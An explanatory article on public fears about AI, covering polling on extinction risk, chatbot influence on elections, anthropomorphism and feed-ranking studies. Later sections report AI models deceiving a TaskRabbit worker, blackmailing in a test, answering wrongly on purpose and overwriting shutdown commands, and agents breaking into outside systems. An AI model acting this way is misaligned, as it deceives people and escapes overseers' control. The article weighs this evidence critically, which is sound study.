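# Fears that AI harms democracy, social connection or survival, and how far they are justified

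## What people fear from AI, and how a fear can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer programs that do things once thought to need human judgement, such as recognising a face, choosing what to show a reader or answering a question in ordinary language. Public worry about AI grew quickly after OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in late 2022. People fear that AI will control what they see and what institutions decide about them, that it will damage elections, that it will weaken the ties between people, and that it will end human life.

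These fears concern different kinds of AI system. A ranking algorithm decides which posts or videos a person sees on a social network, and in what order. A scoring system turns facts about someone, such as income, address or past arrests, into a number that an official or employer uses to decide whether to grant a benefit, offer an interview or send a patrol. A chatbot converses in ordinary language, and nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Image and video generators turn a written description into pictures or recordings; a realistic one that shows something that never happened is called a deepfake. An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction between steps. Evidence about one kind of system rarely settles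 a fear about another. For example, evidence about how well ranking algorithms hold people's attention doesn't show whether an agent could break into a company's servers.

### What people tell pollsters

Most of the polling is American. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 respondents were more concerned and 9% were more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Five years earlier the shares were 37% and 18%. Concern among people over 30 rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, but among those under 30 it has kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

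In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that way. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) sorts the reasons that the 57% gave in their own words. The most common, given by 27% of them, was that AI erodes human skills and connections. False information came up in 18% of answers, people's ability to control AI in 17%, and crime or other malicious use in 11%.

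More people express each fear when asked closed questions, where they choose from listed answers. Half of the same Pew sample expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to help. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,446 adults, reported in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), two-thirds worried that people would abandon relationships with other people for AI companions, and 77% worried that someone could use AI to stir up political chaos. In the Pew survey, 60% wanted AI to have no role in governing the country. People are also reluctant to give AI much smaller roles. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 34% would let AI assist with hiring when a person makes the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole.

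Whether AI threatens human survival became a mainstream polling subject in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents from major companies broke into outside organisations' systems. Quinnipiac University released a national poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September; the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet gives its sample as 1,202 in *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico, and The Blaze reported the results in *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Older polls had asked versions of the same question. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults on 23–27 October 2025, and Android Central covered their answers on AI in *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. In March 2026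 YouGov asked about technology in general and reported the results in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy*. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, as Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Answer |
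|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 (The Blaze) | How large the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 (Android Central) | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
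| YouGov, March 2026 | How concerned they are that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | How likely it is that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

People in other Western countries share this fear. Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain). Depending on the country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Americans were more likely to call destruction almost certain, at 17% against an average of 12% across the six countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a similar difference across nine countries. In a wider Public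 First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review that draws mainly on North American and European surveys, cautions against generalising from them to other regions.

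### How much the question makes the answer

Polls put the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI anywhere from 27% to 73%, depending on the question. The polls were taken up to eleven months apart, so events explain some of the spread, but the wording probably explains more. People can be "concerned" that AI "could potentially threaten" survival because the outcome would be so bad, even if they think it unlikely, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore doesn't measure how many people expect AI to kill them. The 17% who told Public First that destruction was almost certain come closer to that group, though some of them may have picked the strongest option to express alarm.

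Asking people how likely an outcome is does not solve the problem. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% called it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it, and 61% called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both likely. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile because the first attributes the loss of control to AI's intellect. A likely explanation is that many people judge each statement separately and use "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine it". Majorities also found it likely that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can (64%) and that it will help solve problems like cancer and climate change (60%).

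How common a fear appears also depends on whether people are prompted. In Pew's 2025 survey, 17% of the worried 57% brought up control over AI on their own, which is about one adult in ten. When the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked directly in September 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The surveys asked different questions in different years, but raising a concern unprompted takes at least some prior thought, and agreeing that it is important takes none. People can also hold the fear without giving it priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI there.

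Poll results on AI policy depend heavily on which answers are offered. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing development because AI is already advanced enough and continuing it for its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options; 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The first poll could be used to support the claim that "half of Americans would halt AI", but the second could not. The order of questions also affects answers. In a study of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, people who first thought about decisions by AI then judged human decision-makers more critically, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*.

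Some findings are similar even when polls word their questions differently. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported 63% and 2% for February 2026, and a May poll by YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2%. Polls also seem fairly consistent in finding more worry about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents. When Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, also found more worry about misuse.

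These survey breakdowns cannot establish how using AI affects fear. Chapman University in California, which surveys Americans about their fears, reported in April 2026 that frequent users of AI were less afraid of it. Familiarity may calm people, frightened people may stay away, or a third trait, such as education or occupation, may drive both. In an older YouGov poll, however, frequent users were more worried about extinction than people who had never used the tools. Pew's 2026 data on age are also evidence against the idea that familiarity calms people, since the under-30s stand out both for their use of AI and for expecting it to harm society.

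A poll also cannot establish whether fearful people are right. Elon University's *Poll: Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* compared the answers of 1,005 adults, questioned in July 2025, with those of several hundred experts. The public was considerably more negative about how AI will affect curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Either group could be wrong, and a larger sample would only measure their disagreement more precisely.

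An experiment can go further on some questions. Critics often complain that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and assigned people at random to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

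That is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that one fear reduces another. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the complaint is often about legislators' time, newspaper space and research funding. These are limited, and showing people a few headlines in an online survey does not test how they are allocated.

### The four links of a causal chain

Hoes and Gilardi could test the complaint because it was a causal claim, that talk of one thing lowers concern about another. Every fear about AI also rests on a causal claim, usually one with more steps. The steps by which a system would produce the harm form a causal chain with four links. The capability must exist, it must reach people, it must change what they do or suffer, and the effect must be large enough to matter to society. Each link needs its own kind of evidence, and a fear is only as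 well supported as the link with the weakest evidence.

Capability is the easiest to test. Researchers give the system a task under controlled conditions and count how often it succeeds, ideally comparing it with people doing the same task with ordinary tools. The results go out of date within months, nearly always because newer systems can do more. A failure also proves less than a success, because better instructions or extra software may reveal an ability that the testers missed. Even a success in the laboratory doesn't show whether anyone will encounter that capability in ordinary life.

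Exposure can be counted from company records, audits of platforms or surveys of use. In 2025, two-thirds of Americans worried that people would leave each other for AI companions. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 49% of adults used chatbots, but only 10% used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. However, surveys miss exposure that people do not notice. For example, 10% of adults were unsure whether they had ever read an AI summary above their search results, and a job applicant may not know that a program scored the application.

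The effect on people is the hardest part to measure, because users of a system differ from non-users before they start. If people who talk to companion chatbots are lonelier than average, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to the chatbot. A randomised trial separates these explanations. Researchers assign people by chance to use the chatbot or not, so the groups start out alike and later differences come from the chatbot or from luck, which statistics can gauge. The usual weaknesses are that trials run for days or weeks, that participants know someone is watching, and that nobody can ethically assign people to serious harm. Asking users directly is cheaper but less reliable, because people are poor at judging slow changes in their own lives. In the Pew survey, 7% of adults said that chatbots hurt their relationships, 6% said they helped, and 35% saw no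 difference.

Evidence of the scale of AI's effects comes from election results, rates of loneliness, benefit records, court judgments and accident reports. A national trend has many causes, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people. A court case can establish in detail that a system injured one person but leave open how many others were harmed in the same way.

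None of the links requires the system to want anything. A fear that depends on a machine being malicious or ambitious involves a further claim, which people make readily because they attribute human traits to machines (anthropomorphism).

### A slanted chatbot before an election

One fear is that a chatbot will swing an election by giving voters a slanted account of the candidates. To test whether a chatbot can give slanted answers, researchers can ask it the same questions about each candidate hundreds of times, and have readers who do not know where the answers came from rate them for slant. Some chatbots may turn out to be slanted, or a company may easily be able to make one so.

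*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the weeks before the 2026 American midterm elections. About 21% of adults said they used or planned to use AI for information about a candidate or ballot issue, and 12% for information about how to vote. These figures probably overstate exposure to any single slant, because they include people who only plan to use AI and adults who will not vote. Users are also spread across competing products, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot.

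To test whether a slanted chatbot changes how people plan to vote, researchers would need to run a trial. They would randomly assign voters to a slanted chatbot, a neutral one or none, and ask how they plan to vote beforehand, immediately afterwards and again some weeks later. Suppose, for illustration, that the slanted chatbot moves 5 in every 100 users from candidate A to candidate B.

If 21 of every 100 voters consult a chatbot and 5% of those switch candidates, about one voter in a hundred changes sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2.1 percentage points. That would change the result of a close race but not of most others. If only half of those users encounter the slanted product, and half of the effect fades before polling day, the margin moves by about half a point. If a rival product slants the other way, the two effects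 may cancel out.

Nobody could detect a shift of that size from the election results, because there is no otherwise identical election without chatbots to compare them with. Estimating it requires measuring separately how many voters are exposed to chatbots and how much that exposure affects them, then multiplying the two. So if a race was close, it is little reassurance that no one has shown AI changed the result. Laboratory evidence that a chatbot can persuade people also gives little cause for alarm while few voters use it.

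### When the harm is rare and very large

Elections recur, so researchers can learn from one to the next. That isn't possible with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. People also judge existential risk differently, for reasons beyond its size.

The standard way to compare risks is to multiply the probability of a harm by its magnitude. For example, a scoring system that wrongly rejected 1 in 100 of a million benefit claims each year would almost certainly harm 10,000 people a year. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive would cause an average of 8 million deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die. By this measure the unlikely event is far worse. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a claimant can appeal and the agency can repay the money and repair the system.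 A 1 in 1,000 chance each year also adds up to about 5% over fifty years.

The weakness of this calculation is the probability, which no one can estimate by counting past extinctions the way the benefits agency can count its errors. Ten years without disaster would be weak evidence that the risk is low, because that would happen about 90% of the time even if the true risk were 1% a year. Experts' published estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ widely. If the guess changes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the average falls from 8 million deaths a year to 8,000. Some people also count the future generations who would never be born. The loss then becomes so large that almost any probability above zero outweighs every present harm, which critics take as a reason to distrust the whole calculation.

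A probability given without reasons should therefore carry little weight, whether it is high or low. Reasons can come from the parts of the chain that people can observe: what systems can do in tests, how much access and authority companies give them, and whether they follow their instructions when they could do otherwise. Beyond that, the case for extinction depends on argument, because extinction would settle the question but nobody could study it afterwards.

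## Attributing human traits to machines

People often express fears about AI in terms of mental states, saying that a chatbot wants to keep its users, an agent schemes against its makers, or a machine hates us. They talked about computers this way long before any program could write an essay. The best-known early case involved a simple program whose workings are easy to follow.

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold typed conversations. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them, and inserted some of the parts into a stock phrase. For example, if someone typed "It seems that you hate me", a rule for "you" and "me" could drop the opening words, keep "hate", and produce "What makes you think I hate you". The rule worked the same way whatever word stood between "you" and "me". When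 ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a general remark, such as "Please go on", or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He added that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

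Knowing how ELIZA worked didn't stop people from confiding in it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it over many months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. This is an anecdote, and Weizenbaum took no measurements. But the program itself was as he described it. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code from his archives reproduced the conversation he had published, except in two places. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, and never meant to invent a chatbot. Researchers now use "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit an AI system with intelligence or consciousness when it mimics human expression well enough (*AI Narrative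 Breakdown*, 2026).

### Why people see minds in machines

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the most influential psychological explanation of why this tendency is strong in some situations and weak in others. It sets out three causes.

People attribute human traits to machines for three reasons. First, they know far more about human minds than about any other kind, so they fall back on that knowledge when something unfamiliar acts. Humanlike features make this more likely. An object's eyes or voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me?*, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* adds gestures for robots. Second, people want to predict what the things around them will do, and "it's angry" is a quick explanation for a machine that misbehaves. Third, people need company, and those who lack social connection are more likely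 to find a companion in something that isn't a person.

Chatbots can engage all three. They use language, which *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* counts among the humanlike features of AI characters. Their answers are hard to predict from their workings, and they are available at any hour to someone who is lonely. The need to predict may matter most for fears about AI. If people who are anxious about an unpredictable system are more inclined to see a mind in it, fear could encourage anthropomorphism as well as result from it. This is a reasonable inference from the theory, but the three psychologists did not test it on chatbots.

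Fluent text in the first person probably strengthens the effect. ELIZA used "I" only as a replacement for the user's "you" when it repeated a sentence back. A large language model can write several paragraphs about its hopes and fears, and keep them consistent when the user asks questions. When a person says "I'm frightened", that is good evidence of fear, because they learned the word in connection with their own feelings. A language model is trained on text full of such sentences, so it would produce them whether or not it felt anything. A developer can also train it to deny having feelings, and that denial is no better as evidence.

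It is hard to say how many people believe that chatbots feel. TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'* covered research in which a majority credited chatbots with at least some consciousness, but "some" covers both people who think chatbots may be slightly conscious and people who are fully convinced. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2026, and 68% agreed at least somewhat with the statement in its title. Someone thinking of their dog would also agree, so the result gives no figure for AI. Even a question about robots alone would not measure what many people believe about AI, because robots are not what they associate with it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots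 and 8% robots or science fiction.

Asking people whether they think a chatbot has a mind is more reliable than inferring it from how they use one. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 26% of people who use AI companions had used one to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, but people also use books for this without thinking that the books have minds.

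### What "wants" can mean

An engineer who says that an AI agent "wants" to stay switched on may mean only that, during a test, it overwrote the command that would have shut it down. This is a claim about behaviour, and a record of the agent's actions can settle it.

She may mean that the agent adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome, so that when testers block one way of staying on, it finds another. Philosophers and AI researchers often call this goal-directedness. Testers can look for it by moving the file or adding an obstacle. A goal-directed agent will often still reach the same result, while an agent that overwrote the command by accident is unlikely to.

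Or she may mean that the agent feels a desire to stay on. No one has an agreed test for feelings in a machine, but the question matters because a system that could suffer might deserve protection. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) point out in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people think it worthy of moral care and whether they hold it accountable. Holding a machine accountable can mislead people. If a claimant blames "the computer" for rejecting a benefit claim, the agency that bought the program may escape blame.

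The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method of prediction, the intentional stance, that shows how a thing can pursue goals without feeling anything. An observer treats the thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act sensibly on them. People play against chess computers this way. They cannot follow the computer's calculations during a game, but if they assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, they will correctly expect it to take an unprotected queen.

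World champion Garry Kasparov wrote that he beat Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, in 1996 by working out its priorities, such as winning pieces and attacking the king, and giving it nothing definite to aim for. Deep Blue's moves served a goal, but it did not enjoy chess or want to prove itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people can be sure it lacked these feelings because programmers understood its code in detail.

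Dennett went further and held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system does, the system really has beliefs and desires, and nothing more is required. Many philosophers disagree, but the dispute makes little difference to safety. For example, a chess player who ignored Deep Blue's "desire" to win because the machine felt nothing would have lost to it.

The intentional stance is also easy to overuse. Describing a system in terms of goals is useful only when it helps predict behaviour that a simpler description would miss. The stance works for a thermostat, but saying "it wants the room to be warm" predicts nothing more than saying "it turns on the heating below 19 degrees".

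### Treating AI as a person, or as a mere machine

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI much more capable than people would probably wipe out humanity, but they reject some popular arguments for that conclusion, such as the claim that AI systems will take revenge for being made to work without pay. This claim assumes that any intelligent system has human emotions, but a machine can be intelligent without whatever makes people vengeful.

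They call the opposite mistake "mechanomorphism", the assumption that AI must behave like a stereotypical machine and so can't do what people do. Their main example is again Kasparov, who told an interviewer in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, which Kasparov had thought no computer would do. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", but still described the machine's style as inflexible after he won the match. He lost to it a year later. Deep Blue searched huge numbers of continuations and scored them with a fairly simple method, which led it, without human intuition, to moves that people find by intuition.

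The same mistake can also make AI seem dangerous for the wrong reason. Some people imagine a system that carries on with its task until everyone is dead, never realising that nobody wanted this. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system good enough at predicting the world to do so much damage would also predict what its operators had meant. They worry that it would not act on that knowledge.

The chess example shows that a machine can match a human ability by a completely different method, but not that machines can match every human ability. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which made searching through possible moves unusually effective, and many tasks have neither. Calling a sceptic mechanomorphic therefore doesn't establish that a system can do the task in question, which has to be tested.

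Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that people who fear extinction from AI are mistaken. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls general AI an illusion that distracts from governing digital technology. General AI means a system with the broad, flexible intelligence of a person. His research group, the Internet Governance Project, summarized an earlier version of the paper in *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), which lists three connected fallacies. Mueller argues that the idea of humanlike general intelligence in a machine is flawed, that people wrongly attribute human goals, desires and a motive of self-preservation to machines, and that they misjudge the power that superior calculation would bring.

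His point about self-preservation is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must fear death. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, and software doesn't acquire one just by becoming more capable. However, the better-known argument for extinction doesn't depend on that drive. It holds that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off (instrumental convergence). This argument assumes that the system is capable and strongly goal-directed, and either assumption could be wrong. Mueller, Yudkowsky and Soares all reject the idea that machines automatically have human motives, but they disagree about how capable and how goal-directed AI systems can become.

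### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

Researchers, including those who test AI systems, can also read too much into a machine's behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. The paper's twelve researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They argue that the evidence so far resembles the evidence that once persuaded scientists that apes could learn language. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems.

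In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she reportedly signed "water bird", which seemed to be a phrase she had invented. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded every exchange and counted the signs, he found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the right ones without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and just repeated a request for an orange. A simpler explanation than language use was that he kept signing until someone gave him what he wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

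Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on AI. In one famous story, GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit during testing and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Accounts often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which GPT-4 couldn't do. The testers did not publish their instructions to the model, so outsiders can't check whether the testers also hinted at the lie.

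Many studies also lack a control condition, a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one experiment, a model gave more wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge when researchers told it to answer wrongly than when they told it to answer correctly. The researchers took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions.

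The story around a test can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a tester tells a model to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, it may sometimes finish the task and sometimes shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. The model might waver there too, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The researchers make a related criticism of an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model in a fictional office blackmailed an employee. The scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in normal use.

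Their last complaint is about loaded words. In one study, models read transcripts of conversations and identified which ones came from tests more accurately than chance. Its title says that language models "often know when they are being evaluated". Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They also object to saying that a model "pretends", because pretending requires an identity of one's own to keep separate from the role. They compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster on demand, and whose performance reveals little about what the actor believes or how the actor will behave offstage.

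Researchers whose work was criticized have accepted much of the criticism, especially the need for better controls. They defend anecdotes only as a way to refute a developer's claim that its model always follows certain rules, since a single clear violation is enough, however artificial the situation. They also say that the blackmail study was openly presented as a stress test.

Defenders of describing models in mental terms draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with an actor. They argue that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe a character's beliefs and desires. Most users meet the helpful assistant character, so its tendencies matter for safety whatever underlies it. Some mental words are also hard to avoid. Strategic deception, for example, means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver takes to be false, and a definition that left out belief would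 describe something else.

The critics have a stronger case about how often models misbehave than about whether they can. Without a control condition, a striking transcript can't show how common the behaviour is or what caused it. But a model that is only playing a role can still delete files if a company connects it to its computers. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a system able to cause harm creates some risk even if it has no tendency to do so. They consider that risk less serious, because people can tell a fully obedient system what to do. That is reassuring only if the person giving the instructions means well. Their paper appeared in July 2025, a year before the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Those break-ins affected real organisations, so they were not fiction, but this doesn't establish what drove the agents' behaviour.

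A good control condition doesn't always end the argument. In one case, other researchers repeated a study of apparent scheming without the ambiguity in its set-up, and the behaviour went away. Wainstock, who had worked on the original study, accepted the result but argued that it didn't rule out scheming. The ambiguity might have confused the model, or the model might have exploited it. To tell these apart, researchers would need a case in which confusion and scheming lead to different behaviour.

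### Testing a fear by restating it

These disputes suggest a way to check any fear that relies on mental words. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* asks for "clear descriptions of what machines do", and a reader can start by replacing "wants", "knows" or "hates" with what the system does and under what conditions, then asking whether the harm still follows. If it does, the reader can look at the evidence that the system behaves this way and ask whether anyone has excluded simpler explanations. The model may have been playing a role, following the wording of the prompt or making a mistake.

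The claim "An AI agent will stop people from switching it off because it wants to finish its job" can be restated without the word "wants": "An agent with a task will sometimes block a shutdown that would leave the task unfinished." The restated claim still describes a harm, since people lose control of the agent whether or not it feels anything. There is some evidence for this behaviour. In one test that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models had to solve a series of maths problems and were ordered to shut down partway through. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly told them not to. Conflicting instructions may explain this, in which case clearer ones might prevent it. But ordinary users give conflicting instructions all the time, so the fear is still reasonable, although it is uncertain how often this would happen outside a test.

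The claim that "AI will turn on humanity because it resents working without pay" is much weaker. Without the resentment, there is no reason to expect that AI systems would attack people because they work without pay. A different fear is that a language model might imitate the stories about rebellious robots in the human writing it learned from, and act one out while it controls real equipment. That fear would need its own evidence, and paying the machines would not address it.

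"Chatbots lie to voters" would be more accurate as "Chatbots give some voters false information about when and how to vote." A liar knows the truth and says something else, whereas a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election may have given the date of a different election by mistake. A voter who relies on that date misses the vote in either case. To justify the word "lie", testers would have to show that the same chatbot gives the right date in other circumstances, for example to supporters of one party but not the other. Even then, they should check the chatbot's instructions. If a company or a campaign told it to mislead those voters, the people responsible are the liars, and correcting the chatbot's information about elections won't stop them.

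## Ranking algorithms and control over what people see

Social networks used to show people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most now default to a feed ranked by an algorithm. The order matters because a quarter of American adults name social media as their main source of news, according to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. If angry posts draw more reactions, a program that ranks posts by expected reactions will put them near the top. This is a testable version of users' frequent complaint that the algorithm wants them angry.

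### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, the ranking program first gathers candidates. These are recent posts from accounts the person follows, plus posts from strangers that similar users liked. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this person is to like it, comment on it or share it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

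score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Real systems predict many more reactions, remove posts that break the rules and mix in advertisements, but the sum is enough to show how an angry post can rank above others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company weights a like at 1 and a comment or a share at 10.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
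| A council explains its new bus routes | 12% | 1% | 2% | 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.42 |
| A resident insults the councillors responsible | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.85 |

Fewer people would like the insult, but it scores twice as high because people stop to argue with it. This can happen without anyone at the company preferring anger. If the company cut the weight of a comment to 1, the council's post would score higher, at 0.33 to 0.31.

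Critics fear that such feeds polarise people. They usually mean affective polarisation, in which supporters of one party come to dislike supporters of another. Critics also fear that a program that learns what people like will stop showing them opposing views, leaving them in a "filter bubble" or "echo chamber". A third fear is that a feed's owner will adjust the ranking to favour certain accounts. If the company in the example tripled the scores of accounts it favoured, including the council's, the bus post's score would rise to 1.26 and it would rank above the insult, and readers would have no way of knowing why.

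Each of these fears could be justified without the others. A feed could favour one party without making anyone more hostile. It could also show people plenty of their opponents' posts, but select the nastiest ones and so make people more hostile.

Some evidence suggests that ranking posts by users' reactions selects divisive ones. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel about their political allies and opponents. Posts from the ranked feed tended to leave them feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from the chronological feed did. The study measured immediate feelings after single posts, so it doesn't show whether months of ranked posts change how people feel in general.

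### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments that could test lasting effects. In one experiment, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December and left a comparison group on ranked feeds.

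The people who moved spent much less time on both platforms and reacted to fewer posts. They also saw more political content. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half. But after three months, the groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, knowledge of the news or turnout.

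The results are also relevant to filter bubbles. Ranking slightly increased the share of content from like-minded sources, from 48.1% on Facebook's chronological feed to 53.7% on the ranked one. It also slightly increased the share from opposing sources, from 18.7% to 20.7%. Even without ranking, people saw more than twice as much from like-minded sources as from opposing ones, which reflects whom they had chosen to follow.

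Another of the Meta experiments, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. Guess was also the lead author of a study that removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months, which didn't change polarisation either (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

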